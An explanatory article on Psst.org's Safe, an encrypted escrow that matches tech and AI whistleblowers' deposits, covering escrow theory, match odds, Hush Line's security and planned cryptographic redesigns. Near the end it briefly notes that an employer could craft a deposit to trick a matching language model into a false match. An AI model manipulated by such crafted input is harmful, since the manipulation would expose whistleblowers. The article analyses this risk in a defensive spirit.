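# Psst.org and its information escrow for tech and AI whistleblowers

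## Why insiders wait for one another, and what Psst set out to change

Psst.org, or Psst, is a US nonprofit that helps people in technology companies and government disclose information of public interest. Jennifer Gibson, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras, who had all worked in whistleblower support, founded it in September 2024. It offers free legal advice and help dealing with journalists. Since 20 January 2025 it has also run the Safe, an encrypted web-based deposit box. An insider (a current or former worker or contractor with non-public knowledge of an organisation) can leave a concern there and ask Psst to act on it only if someone else reports something similar.

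### The first-mover problem

Psst designed the Safe to address what Gibson, speaking to TIME, called the "first mover problem". Several people in a company may share a worry, but whoever speaks first bears most of the risk, so they all keep quiet and none of them finds out about the others. Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive who gave journalists more than 100,000 company records in 2022, admits that he waited many months for colleagues to step forward first, according to *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Insiders have reason to fear speaking up. People who reported violence by a co-worker suffered large falls in employment and earnings that lasted at least five years, according to 2023 work by Adams-Prassl and colleagues cited by VoxDev, a site that summarises economic research.

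In *Whisper Networking* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), Gibson recounted an example from Meta during the war in Gaza. Three people at the company each had part of the information on how it was moderating posts about the war. Two were working with different journalists and the third with a civil society group, and the story never came out. All three had already dared to talk to someone, so fear of going first cannot fully explain why. They lacked a common place where somebody could see that their information belonged together. Psst is trying to provide such a place, as well as safety in numbers.

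### Information escrow and Callisto

Psst's remedy is an older idea called an information escrow, in which a third party holds information and passes it on only under an agreed condition. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, worked out a version for accusations, with sexual harassment at universities as their main case. A student lodges an allegation with a trusted agent, who keeps it sealed until a set number of allegations against the same person, called the threshold, have arrived, and then forwards them all together. With a threshold of two, the second allegation triggers the release of both. The student can still complain openly at any time.

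Ayres, a law professor at Yale, and Unkovic, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, compare the victims' position to the "stag hunt" of game theory, in which two hunters do best by acting together but cannot talk to each other. Harassment victims are worse off than the hunters because they often do not know whether there is another victim. A lone accuser is easy to discredit and punish. She may also doubt whether what happened to her counts as harassment, though less so once she hears that others objected to the same behaviour. An escrow can change her decision because it commits her to accusing only if somebody else does too. Because she cannot tell whether she is the first or second to file, investigators have less reason to dismiss the later allegation as a copy of the earlier one.

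The drawback of an escrow is that some people who would have complained openly will use it instead, and their allegations may stay sealed forever. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university to weigh this drawback against the benefit. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly if there were no escrow, that 5% of those would switch to the escrow once it existed, and that 15% of the otherwise silent victims would use it. If a professor has harassed two students and there is no escrow, the chance that at least one complains is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With an escrow, each student has a 9.5% chance of complaining openly and a 14% chance of making a deposit. The chance of an investigation is then 1 − 0.905² (at least one open complaint) plus 0.14² (two matching deposits), or about 20.1%.

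The gain grows with the number of victims. With four victims, the escrow raises the chance from 34.4% to 40.7%, but with only one, it lowers the chance from 10% to 9.5%. Across the assumed mix of harassers, the chance rises from 27.3% to 31.2%, and about three-quarters of deposits are never matched. The inputs came from informal questions to professors and students, and Ayres and Unkovic call estimates of this kind speculative, so the percentages matter little. The more important pattern is that an escrow helps most where truthful reports are scarce and several people know of the same wrongdoing, as is often the case when a company is responsible.

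Ayres and Unkovic also considered whistleblowing. They pointed out that laws against retaliation do little about its unofficial forms, such as "freeway therapy", the Los Angeles police practice of transferring officers to posts far from home for reporting misconduct. They sketched an "informant escrow" that would release matched allegations to newspapers.

Callisto, another US nonprofit, put the idea into practice for reports of sexual assault, and Gibson told GIJN that Psst loosely modelled the Safe on it. Data & Society's *Databite No. 56* describes Callisto's campus system, where a student could enter her contact details and her assailant's name, and the authorities received them if someone else reported the same assailant. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) says the system reached 13 universities with over 100,000 students. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and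 colleagues (2018) described a successor that sends matches to independent lawyers, who advise each user and, where appropriate, put users in touch with one another. Encryption keeps the identifying details from Callisto's staff.

The Safe matches entries about the same organisation and a similar concern, whereas Callisto matches entries that identify the same perpetrator by an email address, a phone number or a social media link. The Safe's matching takes more judgement than comparing identifiers, because two engineers at one AI laboratory who both report a safety problem may be describing the same decision or two unrelated ones. Ayres and Unkovic expected this difficulty with any matching on groups. It needs more human work, which adds cost and error, and the threshold is hard to set because one that suits a large history department will hardly suit a tiny classics department. They also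 worried about matching a grave allegation with a mild one, because the person making the grave allegation would be nearly as exposed as if she had come forward alone.

### Do people report more readily in company?

Callisto surveyed over 200 survivors of sexual assault at college about reporting. Rajan and colleagues write that most of them did not think reporting was worthwhile unless they knew the assailant had other victims. Learning of another victim sharply raised both their willingness to report and their expectation of being believed. These findings are only suggestive, because they reflect what people said they would do and come from a survey by the organisation that was building the tool.

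The fear of disbelief probably carries over to workplaces, but matching reports may be scarcer there. Rajan and colleagues cite an estimate that repeat perpetrators commit 90% of college assaults, averaging six each before graduation, so a second victim usually exists. A decision inside an AI company might be known to fifty people or to two. A harassment victim can give a full account of her own case and may need others only to support it, whereas an engineer may hold one document that means little until somebody else explains it.

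A field experiment should eventually give better evidence. Boudreau, Chassang and González-Torres (2025) wrote that they knew of no well-identified evidence on whether reporting escrows work, and set out to produce some with a telephone helpline for garment workers in Bangladesh. They assigned factories at random and trained workers in 167 of them. In 53 factories, workers learned of an escrow that counts reports by factory floor and type of issue, which tests whether worry about reputation keeps people silent. In another 52, the escrow counts reports by manager and type of issue, which tests whether fear of retaliation by that manager keeps them silent. The other 62 had only the helpline. All workers could still report on their own.

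The only result so far is for the training, which raised calls about non-urgent labour issues by 44% but did not raise calls about urgent ones, the category that includes physical and sexual harassment. Urgent calls were very rare before the study, at about 0.014 a month per factory, or roughly one every six years. The 2025 brief gives no results for the escrows. Neither does *Whistleblowing and Worker Wellbeing*, the project page of G²LM|LIC, the research programme that supports the study, though it describes the experiment as completed and gives the number of factories as 158.

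Evidence for Action, which also funded the trial, hopes it will help improve escrows in the United States. Even a clear success would apply only partly to Psst. Clothing brands subscribe to the helpline on behalf of their suppliers, and a factory that ignores it risks losing their business. Psst has no such leverage over AI companies. Boudreau and colleagues list reasons why an escrow might fail anywhere: workers may not expect anyone else to use it, may distrust whoever runs it, or may want action sooner than a threshold allows. Distrust is especially damaging because, as *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* points out, an escrow can't help a victim who trusts it if the other victims stay away.

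Experience with escrows for settlement offers gives some reason for caution. Ayres and Unkovic cite laboratory experiments in which Linda Babcock and Claudia Landeo let Carnegie Mellon students deposit sealed offers, and bargaining became substantially more efficient. Nebraska began giving real litigants a similar option in 2001. They deposited 252 offers, one case settled, and the state ended the programme in 2004.

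Gibson told TIME that, in her experience, whistleblowers who came forward as a group tended to fare better than those who did so alone. That fits the theory, although groups may also form more easily when the evidence is already strong.

### Founders, board and money

Gibson is a US lawyer based in Britain. She spent ten years at Reprieve, a human rights group in London, where she worked on US drone strikes under the title "Head of Extrajudicial Killings". While there, she saw national security whistleblowers go to jail with what she thought was little help from organisations like her own. She then ran the whistleblower protection programme at The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports people who share public-interest information with the press. Her clients there included MacGann and Daniel Motaung, a Meta whistleblower. She began at Psst as legal director, and it named her executive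 director in March 2026.

Scorah grew up as a Jehovah's Witness in Vancouver, left the religion, and wrote a memoir about it. She later co-founded Lioness, which helps whistleblowers publish their stories. Petras, a former journalist, headed operations at The Signals Network.

Mary Inman, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers for 30 years, chairs the board. Its other founding members, according to Psst's *About US*, are MacGann, the fraud specialist Kelly Richmond Pope and Ed Pierson, who raised the alarm about Boeing's 737 MAX. MacGann's statement to GIJN that Psst's system was already solving the first-mover problem is therefore a board member's opinion.

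Psst's funding is only partly public. In a request for support on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Psst listed $400,000 from a single Silicon Valley Community Fund grant and $16,000 from individuals. The founders declined to tell CJR who the individual donors were. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025), an article for the news site Semafor, reports that Petras later described the sources as a private tech foundation and individual donors, but it does not name the foundation. It is fair to ask where the technology money comes from, because Psst invites complaints about technology companies.

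### What Psst wants to do for AI insiders

Psst wants to hear from people who would not call themselves whistleblowers, and it invites deposits as small as "one line of code that is a red flag". Gibson argues that after Frances Haugen took internal documents out of Facebook in 2021, companies drew the wrong lesson, locking down information and watching their staff more closely. As a result, Gibson told GIJN, "people have fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle". A system that relies on one brave person to give a complete account will therefore receive fewer such accounts each year.

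Much of what worries insiders about AI is also legal. Jones notes that US whistleblower protections often apply only when a company has violated a specific statute, and most of those statutes predate AI. In April 2025, for example, anonymous insiders disclosed that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, an episode included in the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) case studies. An employee who thought the new schedule was reckless might have had no violation to report, but Psst would still want the information.

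The plan is less developed for workers outside the United States. Psst has staff in Europe, and Inman represents clients abroad whose cases have a US connection, but near the end of the Safe's first year GIJN found that the service was available only in English.

### Should the company hear first?

One objection is that the employer should get the first chance to fix the problem. Jones says companies need reporting channels good enough to deal with concerns before employees become whistleblowers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* quotes an advocate of such channels who argues that they stop small issues from growing into crises. The objection is stronger against an escrow, because the company may not know that anything is wrong while a deposit waits for a match, so the problem goes unfixed. The disagreement also has practical consequences, since GIJN found that Psst advises insiders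 to consider avoiding human resources hotlines.

AIWI, which also profiles Psst for insiders looking for help, reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22 of them, six with named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous. On its findings page, AIWI reports that most of the named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside, though in its announcement it says all six did. Jack Poulson spent about a month seeking explanations within Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. Shane Jones told Microsoft that its image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures before he went to regulators, and he still works at the company.

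These cases answer the charge that insiders who go public have skipped the internal route. They cannot show how often that route works, because employees whose managers fixed the problem don't become case studies. AIWI also worked from public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. The companies' attitudes vary considerably. According to Transformer, some publish their whistleblowing policies, while one served AIWI with a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its employees whether they supported internal channels.

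## How the Safe stores and matches deposits, and who can read them

### Making a deposit

Psst first asks visitors to the Safe whether they are using a work computer, phone or network. If they are, their employer may already have logged the visit, so Psst tells them to leave, clear the browser's cache and return on a personal device. That device should also have no employer software, since a work app may let the company track what they do. Encryption does not protect insiders whose employer can see their screen. A banner also recommends Tor Browser, which relays traffic through several computers so that people watching the network cannot tell which site someone is visiting.

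The insider then describes the concern in writing. AIWI's *Psst.org*, a guide to getting Psst's help, says that anyone asking for a lawyer should give details of the case, the kind of support they want and a safe way to reach them. Psst prefers a contact on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, or an address at an encrypted email service such as Proton Mail. The first message should not include documents, other attachments or classified government information. AIWI's *Psst*, another profile of the organisation, notes that the Safe does not accept "document dumps". Deposits therefore usually describe a concern without including the evidence for it. This leaves less for a thief to steal if the Safe is broken into, but it also means that a lawyer comparing two deposits has only the insiders' descriptions to work from.

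Depositors also choose what Psst may do with the description. Psst can keep it encrypted until it matches another deposit, send it to the legal team immediately, or store it privately with a date stamp in case the depositor wants to act later. Depositors who choose either option that involves a lawyer confirm that they are seeking legal advice, which Psst says makes the information privileged. Psst aims to answer requests for support within three business days.

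Private storage would suit someone who wants a dated record of events at work but has not decided whether to act on them. It is doubtful whether the option works. CJR described it as available in February 2025, but GIJN reported that November that it was not yet operational. Psst still listed it on the Safe's login page in August 2026, but in December 2026 Psst's introduction to the system, *Safe*, offered only immediate help or waiting for a match. Insiders would be wise to ask Psst before relying on it. The option may also be harder to build than it looks, because the Safe's software normally encrypts a message for its recipient to read, whereas private storage should let only the depositor read it.

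### How Psst's lawyers look for a match

Someone who chooses to wait can tag the deposit with the name of the organisation, the department and the type of concern. Psst's lawyers search these tags by hand for deposits that look alike. Psst says that when they find a likely pair, a lawyer decrypts both to confirm the match and then contacts each depositor separately to discuss legal options. Neither depositor learns who the other is or what the other wrote. TIME reported that if both consent, Psst can bring them together to discuss the issue and perhaps start a lawsuit.

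Suppose an engineer at an AI company deposits a note in March saying that managers cut short a test of a new model. In June a colleague deposits a note labelled with the same company, department and tag, "safety". A lawyer notices the shared tag and opens both notes. If the June note is about the same test, she contacts each engineer. If it is about faulty wiring in the server room, she has read two confidential accounts without finding a match.

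A false match of this kind does limited harm because the reader is a lawyer with a duty of confidentiality, and neither the employer nor the other depositor learns anything. But some people choose to wait because they don't want anyone to read their account yet, and they lose that choice when somebody else happens to pick the same tags. Psst's description of the procedure does not cover whether the lawyers tell them when this happens.

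The lawyers can read the tags from the start because they need them to search for matches. The description and contact details stay encrypted during the wait. At a large company, the tags may reveal little about the depositor, but if the department has six people and only two work on the problem, the tags nearly identify the depositor. Psst makes tagging optional, and leaving out the department is safer, but a deposit with fewer tags is harder to match.

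Inman, the board's chair, has said that the keys stay locked until there is a match. This is accurate if a match means two similar sets of tags, but if it means two people reporting the same problem, a lawyer has to use the key to find out whether there is a match. Elsewhere, Psst's website says that after a match depositors can choose to have their information decrypted and sent to the legal team, which would give them more control. The Safe's login page is probably the better guide, because it describes the procedure in the most detail and depositors consent to it by continuing.

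According to TIME, a lawyer has access to the decryption key throughout, so nothing technical stops the lawyers from opening a deposit early. That is normal for an encrypted tip line, since somebody has to be able to read the tips. The Safe is unusual because its recipients promise to wait, and depositors have to trust them to do so.

Only a few people are involved, including some besides the founders. The legal team includes Gibson and a staff attorney, and Psst advertised for a 2026–27 legal fellow whose work would include helping to manage the Safe and handling first requests for support. Psst did not specify in the advertisement who may use the key. It plans to reduce the need for trust by having software do the matching, so that nobody reads a deposit before a match, but in December 2026 it still described such a system as upcoming.

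### How likely is a match?

A waiting depositor's chance of a match depends on how many people know of the problem and how willing each of them is to use the Safe. If *n* people know, and each deposits independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least two deposits is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The first term subtracted is the chance that nobody deposits, and the second is the chance that exactly one person does. With ten people who each have a 0.1 probability of depositing, the result is 1 − 0.349 − 0.387, or about 26%. The table gives this and other cases, including what would happen if Psst waited for three deposits before opening any.

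| People who know | Chance that each deposits | Two or more deposits | Three or more deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1% | impossible |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 26% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 85% | 62% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 97% | 89% |

Psst promises to make contact if "someone else" raises a similar concern, which implies a threshold of two deposits for a match. At that threshold, if ten people know of a problem, raising each person's chance of depositing from 0.1 to 0.3 more than triples the chance of a match. A threshold of three would match each depositor with more people, but at the 0.1 chance it would leave 93% of such problems without a match. A threshold of two seems sensible for a young service with few users.

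These figures assume that everyone describes the problem the same way. Suppose instead that each depositor is equally likely to choose either of two reasonable tags, such as "safety" or "misleading the public", and that lawyers open only deposits with identical tags. For ten people, the 26% chance of a match falls to 17% and the 85% chance falls to 73%. A person searching by hand can find more matches by noticing that two different tags might refer to the same decision, but lawyers who search more loosely will also open more unrelated deposits.

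The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. A news story might prompt several colleagues to deposit in the same week, or a round of dismissals might frighten them all off. And an insider who has never heard of the Safe won't deposit at all. Gibson told GIJN that Psst needed to make more people aware of the matching feature, so the rows with low probabilities are probably more realistic for most workplaces.

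The first-year figures fit that guess. Gibson told GIJN in November 2025 that Psst had received roughly 100 requests for support, including submissions from 55 people through a beta version of the Safe. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. If that was also true of the 55, most of them used the Safe as a confidential way to reach a lawyer, and no more than 27 used it as an escrow and were waiting for a match. Those 27 could have come from anywhere in the technology industry or government.

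Psst had still found at least one match, which is mildly encouraging with so few deposits. But Gibson could not disclose the details, and the two people might already have talked to each other. She hoped that by the end of the second year Psst would have a couple of hundred requests and more people using the matching function. Psst does not appear to have published any figures since.

### Hush Line and the risks of using a browser

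The Safe runs on Hush Line, open-source software from the US nonprofit Science & Design for receiving anonymous tips. JavaScript code in the depositor's browser encrypts each message with the recipient's public key before sending it, so the server receives only scrambled text. Only the matching private key can decrypt it. According to AIWI, only Psst's legal team can decrypt a request made through the Safe.

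Hush Line also has a fallback that encrypts messages on the server, and Psst warns visitors that they must enable JavaScript to get end-to-end encryption. Tor Browser's strictest security setting turns JavaScript off, so a depositor who follows the advice to use Tor and chooses that setting may lose end-to-end encryption. If the fallback runs, the server briefly handles the readable text before encrypting it, and anyone who controlled the server could copy it.

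Leaving JavaScript on brings a different problem, because the browser gets the encryption code from the server each time someone opens the Safe. A hacker who took over the server, or an operator under pressure, could send one visitor altered code that copied the text before encrypting it, and the visitor would probably not notice. The Freedom of the Press Foundation noted in *The long and winding road to safe browser-based cryptography* that why users should trust such code is an old question for whistleblowing platforms in general. An installed app like Signal is less exposed because its users do not fetch its code from a website each time they open it. TIME judged the Safe "marginally more vulnerable to attack" than Signal for this reason.

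Science & Design's *Hush Line Threat Model* assumes that the server's operator acts in good faith and that the sender's computer has no malware. People watching the network can still see a visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and the site's domain, so Hush Line's makers recommend Tor. They also remove IP addresses from the server's access logs, which leaves less for an intruder to find.

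Subgraph, a Canadian security company, examined the software before Psst used it. In its *Hush Line Findings Report* (2024), Subgraph found adequate protection against one user getting at another's data, and no vulnerabilities in the way the software queried its database. It warned that organisations using the hosted version shared one server and database, so a single break-in could put all of them at risk. The server also held the key to messages it had encrypted itself, but not to those encrypted with a recipient's own public key.

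Hush Line responded by offering organisations separate installations. The Safe has its own web address, which suggests it may be one of these. Subgraph finished its work in April 2024, five months before Psst was founded, so it could not check how Psst set up the Safe or who holds the private key. Both matter at least as much as the quality of the code.

When TIME wrote about the Safe in January 2025, depositors also couldn't receive replies through it, so any conversation had to move to an app such as Signal. Micah Lee, an engineer on Hush Line, told TIME that the software met an important need but had "some security and usability tradeoffs". Lee has since developed prototypes for Psst's next version of the Safe, so he is well informed but not neutral. Moving to Signal makes the conversation somewhat safer, because the participants no longer have to trust a web server. But it also means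 that Psst can reach depositors only through the contact details in their deposits, so someone who changes accounts during a long wait for a match may never hear about it.

Hush Line has since begun to advertise chat as well as tip lines. Psst still recommends Signal or encrypted email.

### Is the Safe safer than the alternatives?

Gibson acknowledged these limitations to TIME but argued that the status quo is riskier. If the public keeps relying on the few people willing to ruin their careers, she said, there will not be enough of them. Her argument is persuasive for insiders who would otherwise email a reporter from an ordinary account or confront their employer alone, because the Safe gives them encryption, a lawyer and some warning about their devices before they make a mistake.

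The case for using the Safe is weaker for someone who would otherwise have told nobody. A deposit creates a written record where there was none, and an opponent could sue Psst to try to get the key. An insider who only wants advice can avoid the browser problem by contacting Psst's lawyers on Signal, which they offer for urgent cases. The Safe's additional risks are easiest to justify for people who want to wait for a colleague to come forward, because Signal doesn't offer that.

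Some of the technical weaknesses may be fixable. Major news organisations around the world use SecureDrop, the Freedom of the Press Foundation's system for letting sources contact journalists anonymously. Its current design lacks end-to-end encryption and requires each organisation to keep physical servers on site. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) sets out a replacement that could run on rented cloud servers, where the main danger is that someone forces the cloud company to hand over what it holds.

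The new protocol encrypts messages end to end and hides people's identities from the server when they collect their messages. Sources do not have to store anything on their devices between visits, so an employer or police officer who seizes a laptop has less to find. A message also cannot serve as cryptographic proof that a particular person wrote it, a property called deniability. Berra and colleagues analysed the protocol's security with formal proofs, partly using software called Tamarin, and found that it ran fast enough in a browser to be practical.

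The protocol's main advantage over the Safe would be private two-way conversation without moving to another app. It also has "hybrid" encryption, which combines a conventional method with one designed to resist quantum computers, so an attacker should have to break both. This is useful for deposits that may sit on a server for years.

The foundation is developing WEBCAT, which would let browsers check that a site's code is genuine, because better encryption alone would not solve the problem of altered browser code. The foundation hopes WEBCAT will work across the whole web, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025*. If it does, the Safe might benefit too. Neither project was ready at the end of 2025, and the foundation planned to start integrating the new protocol into SecureDrop during 2026.

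SecureDrop's task is also simpler than the Safe's. Its sources want a journalist to read their message as soon as possible, so nobody has to compare sealed messages or ask for tags that might identify a source. But SecureDrop does not look for connections between tips, and two colleagues who wrote to different newspapers would have no way of finding each other.

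## The planned redesign: proving employment and matching without a human reader

Psst has planned to have software match deposits since at least January 2025, when Gibson told TIME that a closed, secure language model could compare them. "The idea is to remove me from the process," she said.

Later that year Psst worked with the Applied Social Media Lab, a group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. They studied how insiders can prove that they work at a company without giving their names, and how to keep deposits sealed until enough of them match. The collaboration lasted four months, according to the lab's *News* page, and the lab announced the resulting prototypes in May 2026. Psst does not appear to have added any of them to the Safe by December 2026.

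### Proving employment without giving a name

An escrow that opens deposits automatically needs some way to check that they come from insiders. Otherwise, two pranksters could produce a match. The usual check, a confirmation link sent to a work email address, would alert the employer, who can read that account. Nora Trapp, an engineer at the lab, describes three alternatives.

One method of proving employment uses the company's network. Large organisations often own well-known blocks of IP addresses, such as Apple's, which includes every address that begins with 17. A server can therefore recognise a connection from Apple's network by its address. But Apple could also see which sites the visitor was opening, so the lab's prototype hides the destination with a technique called domain fronting. The insider's browser opens an encrypted connection to an innocuous website on a content delivery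 network, a relay service that many large sites share. Inside that connection, the browser names Psst's server as the real destination, and the relay forwards the request there. Psst's server checks the insider's IP address and returns a signed token, which the insider can use later from home. The token shows which company's network the insider was on, but not who they are or when they connected.

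The method proves only that somebody, possibly a visitor, was on the network. Small firms often have no address block of their own. Trapp considers the method good enough for some insiders, especially at government agencies, big technology companies and universities. It is also in tension with Psst's advice to avoid the Safe on a work network. On a work laptop the disguise could fail completely, because employers can set up their own machines to decrypt web traffic for inspection. A personal phone on the office Wi-Fi would be safer.

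Another method relies on a website, such as LinkedIn or GitHub, that has already verified the insider's work email. The lab built a browser extension around TLSNotary, an open-source tool that can prove what a website sent to someone's browser. The extension proves that the insider's LinkedIn account lists a verified address at the company, without revealing the insider's name or the rest of the address. The employer has no part in this and sees nothing. Former employees can also use the method if they verified their address before leaving, so it can't prove that someone still works there. It doesn't work for people who never verified a work address.

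The lab's other method needs only an ordinary email. Mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM, which helps detect forged senders. The signature shows that a message came through the company's server, but anyone who has received an email from the company has one. The lab's tool therefore generates a random grocery list, which the insider emails from their work address to their personal one. The insider then uploads that email, and if the signature is valid and the list matches, the tool issues a credential showing that the insider has an address at the company.

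To the employer, this looks like somebody emailing themselves a shopping list. But the code is public, so a suspicious employer could learn what the lists look like and search old mail for them. Trapp says the tool could work with many other kinds of message, which would make such a search harder. The signature covers the sender's address, so whoever runs the checking server can presumably see who the insider is, even if the credential leaves the name out. Former employees whose accounts have closed can't use this method.

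All three methods keep out strangers better than they keep out the employer. A company runs its own network and mail server, so it can invent as many "employees" as it likes and get a valid credential for each.

### How the Rendezvous Protocol works

The lab's main matching tool, the Rendezvous Protocol, spreads each deposit across several independent servers. It draws on secret sharing, a way of splitting a secret into pieces so that no one can recover it without combining enough of them.

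Suppose the secret is 7. Draw a line that starts at 7, such as 7 + 4*x*, and give three servers its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two servers can work out the secret. Between the first and third values, for example, the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, so it started at 11 − 4 = 7. A server that has only the 11 can't work out where the line started, because a line from any starting point could pass through 11 at *x* = 1. Real systems use very large numbers and a random slope, and they use a curve instead of a line to require more than two pieces.

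A deposit would go through the protocol as follows:

1. The insider's device encrypts the deposit so that only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. The recipient might be Psst, another lawyer or an investigative journalist.
2. The device splits the encrypted deposit into fragments and distributes them among the servers, with a credential proving employment and a tag such as "fraud".
3. The servers file the deposit under that company and type of concern, and wait.
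4. When enough deposits about the same company and type of concern have arrived, each server independently sends its fragments to the recipient.
5. When enough servers have done so, the recipient's device reassembles the deposits and decrypts them with the private key.

In step 4, "enough" means the threshold, the number of matching deposits required, which the recipient sets. In step 5, it means the quorum, the number of servers whose fragments the recipient needs. Suppose the threshold is three deposits and the quorum is two of three servers. After two employees of Company Y have reported fraud, honest servers release nothing. If one dishonest server sends its fragments anyway, the recipient can't reassemble either deposit. After a third employee reports fraud, the recipient can open all three deposits even if one server is offline. A higher threshold would make insiders wait for more colleagues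 without adding protection against dishonest servers. A higher quorum would add that protection, but the system could tolerate fewer server failures.

### Who could still open a deposit early?

A quorum of dishonest servers could reassemble a deposit, but they would get only encrypted text, because the recipient has the private key. Psst would have the key but no fragments, so it would need a quorum of servers to help it read a deposit early. This would be an improvement on the current Safe, where depositors rely on the lawyers' promise to wait.

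The improvement depends on who runs the servers. If Psst controlled two of the three, or picked close allies to run them, the protection would be mostly nominal. Mangipudi, Lu and Kate (2021) warn in *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* that the agents in such a system can collude to unlock messages early, selectively and without detection, and they propose a scheme to deter this. Trapp says the recipient can identify misbehaving servers and perhaps ban them. That works against a rogue server, but not if the recipient is colluding too.

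The tags seem less well protected than the text. Trapp says outsiders can't tell whether one person or many have raised the same concern. But the servers have to sort deposits by company and concern, which suggests each operator can see the tags. An employer that broke into one server might learn that a report of fraud was waiting, though not what it said.

The lab also explored trusted execution environments (TEEs), which could hide the tags as well. A TEE is a sealed area of a processor whose memory stays encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A depositor's device can use a check called remote attestation to confirm which program is running inside before sending anything. The matching software could then compare readable deposits without any person seeing them.

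TEEs require trust in the companies that make the chips, and Trapp acknowledges that some of these have a history of vulnerabilities. She suggests combining TEEs from several manufacturers with the Rendezvous Protocol, so that one flawed chip would not expose everything. That seems sensible, although it makes the system harder to build and inspect. Attestation shows only which program is running, so somebody still has to check that the program is sound. If the Safe remains a website, an attacker who altered its browser code could disable the attestation check.

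### An earlier design with different trade-offs

In 2018, *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* proposed an escrow run by several parties. Its design (SAE) protects some things that the lab's does not. Each server holds only a share of the allegation's key and of a scrambled version of its tags, and the servers must work together even to find out whether two allegations match. The paper formally proves that the allegation, the accuser and the accused stay secret as long as a majority of the servers are honest. With nine servers, an attacker could take over four and learn none of these.

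If five of SAE's nine servers colluded, they could read an allegation and identify its author. The Rendezvous Protocol protects better against collusion, because colluding servers would still need the recipient's key. SAE also needs every server to take part in matching, although the others can identify one that refuses.

SAE's developers tested a prototype with up to nine servers in cities from São Paulo to Seoul. Registering a user took tens of seconds, which they considered acceptable because people would do it only every few months. Loading the database with a million allegations beforehand made little difference, because the work of processing a new allegation does not grow with the number already stored. Speed is therefore unlikely to stop Psst from dividing trust among several servers.

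SAE also lets each person choose their own threshold, whereas in the lab's protocol the recipient sets it. SAE releases a group of matching allegations only when the group is large enough for everyone in it. If three people choose thresholds of two, three and five, SAE releases nothing, because the group of three is too small for the person who chose five. If a fourth person joins with a threshold of three, SAE releases the allegations of everyone except the person who chose five.

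The paper suggests that someone accusing an employer might reasonably want 50 others, or even 5,000. A threshold that high would be useless while the Safe has so few users. Individual thresholds would also let cautious depositors prevent matches for others, since two insiders who would match under a fixed threshold of two would not match if one of them asked for three. But insiders who would never deposit at a threshold of two might do so if they could choose a higher one, so the option could still be worth offering once the Safe has more users.

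### False deposits and broad tags

Any escrow that opens when reports match gives an employer a way to find out whether somebody has reported it. Suppose an AI company suspects that an employee has told Psst about a cancelled safety test. It gets a credential for an invented employee and makes a deposit tagged "AI safety". If two matching deposits are enough to open the escrow and a real deposit has the same tag, the servers release both to Psst. The company never sees the real deposit, but under Psst's current procedure, a lawyer who confirms a match contacts both depositors, so the company would learn that someone had spoken up. Requiring more matching deposits would barely help, because the company could make several false ones.

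Trapp replies that, according to Psst's fieldwork, outsiders posing as insiders at large organisations are a relatively small risk, and that lawyers or journalists would filter out false reports later. The fieldwork is less reassuring about employers than about pranksters, because employers have more to gain. Human review should catch clumsy fakes, but only after a lawyer has opened the genuine deposit. A company that knows what happened could also write a convincing fake. Psst's lawyers could question each depositor before mentioning a match, but someone who asked to hear from Psst only after a match will take any contact as a sign of one.

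SAE tries to deter false allegations by making users register under their real identity, which the servers reveal to a designated authority when their allegation matches others. The servers compare only allegations that are waiting for the same number of further matches. This stops people from filing a fake allegation with a threshold of a thousand and using it to search for real ones without being exposed. The deterrent works only if false accusers fear the law or public disgrace, and a loyal manager acting for the company may fear neither.

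It would also suit Psst's clients badly, because the vast majority of new clients wish to remain anonymous, according to GIJN. SAE's developers recommend that people register long before they have anything to report, perhaps when they join a company, so that registering does not arouse suspicion, but few companies would ask their staff to register with Psst. The lab's anonymous credentials are a better fit, but they leave Psst with no identity to expose when somebody abuses the system.

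Broad tags already cause accidental matches in the Safe, and automation would not prevent them. The lab gives "AI safety" as an example of an issue type. At an AI company, that could cover a rushed evaluation, a stolen model or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Software that compares only tags would also miss more real matches, because no lawyer would notice when two different tags refer to the same decision.

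Gibson's language model might do better on both counts because it could compare what people wrote. It would need readable text, so it couldn't run on servers that have only encrypted fragments, but it might run inside a TEE. However, an employer could write a deposit designed to trick the model into finding a match. The SAE paper also considers looser matching by machine learning but leaves it for future work. It keeps to exact matches because a false match would reveal allegations prematurely.

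### How far the redesign has got

Jones reported in August 2025 that Psst was developing a matching algorithm. In December 2025, Psst wrote on the Safe's login page that it would replace manual matching with "a closed algorithmic system" in the next version. In May 2026, Psst's *Whistleblower Support Directory* still asked depositors a few questions to help the legal team decide whether to decrypt their deposits.

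The lab has published its code, a demonstration of the email-signature tool and a white paper on how an organisation like Psst could use the Rendezvous Protocol. It had hoped to get advice on risks and usability at a roundtable with Psst at RightsCon 2026, a digital rights conference in Lusaka, but the conference was suddenly cancelled. The Applied Social Media Lab (2026) invited people to send comments instead.

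In June 2026, Psst was advertising for a freelance engineer to build the next version of the Safe in about three months. The specifications drew on the lab's prototypes and on work by Micah Lee, and included TEEs, better authentication of depositors and an improved interface. Three months seems short for software that people's careers may depend on, especially as Psst was also looking for volunteers for security testing.

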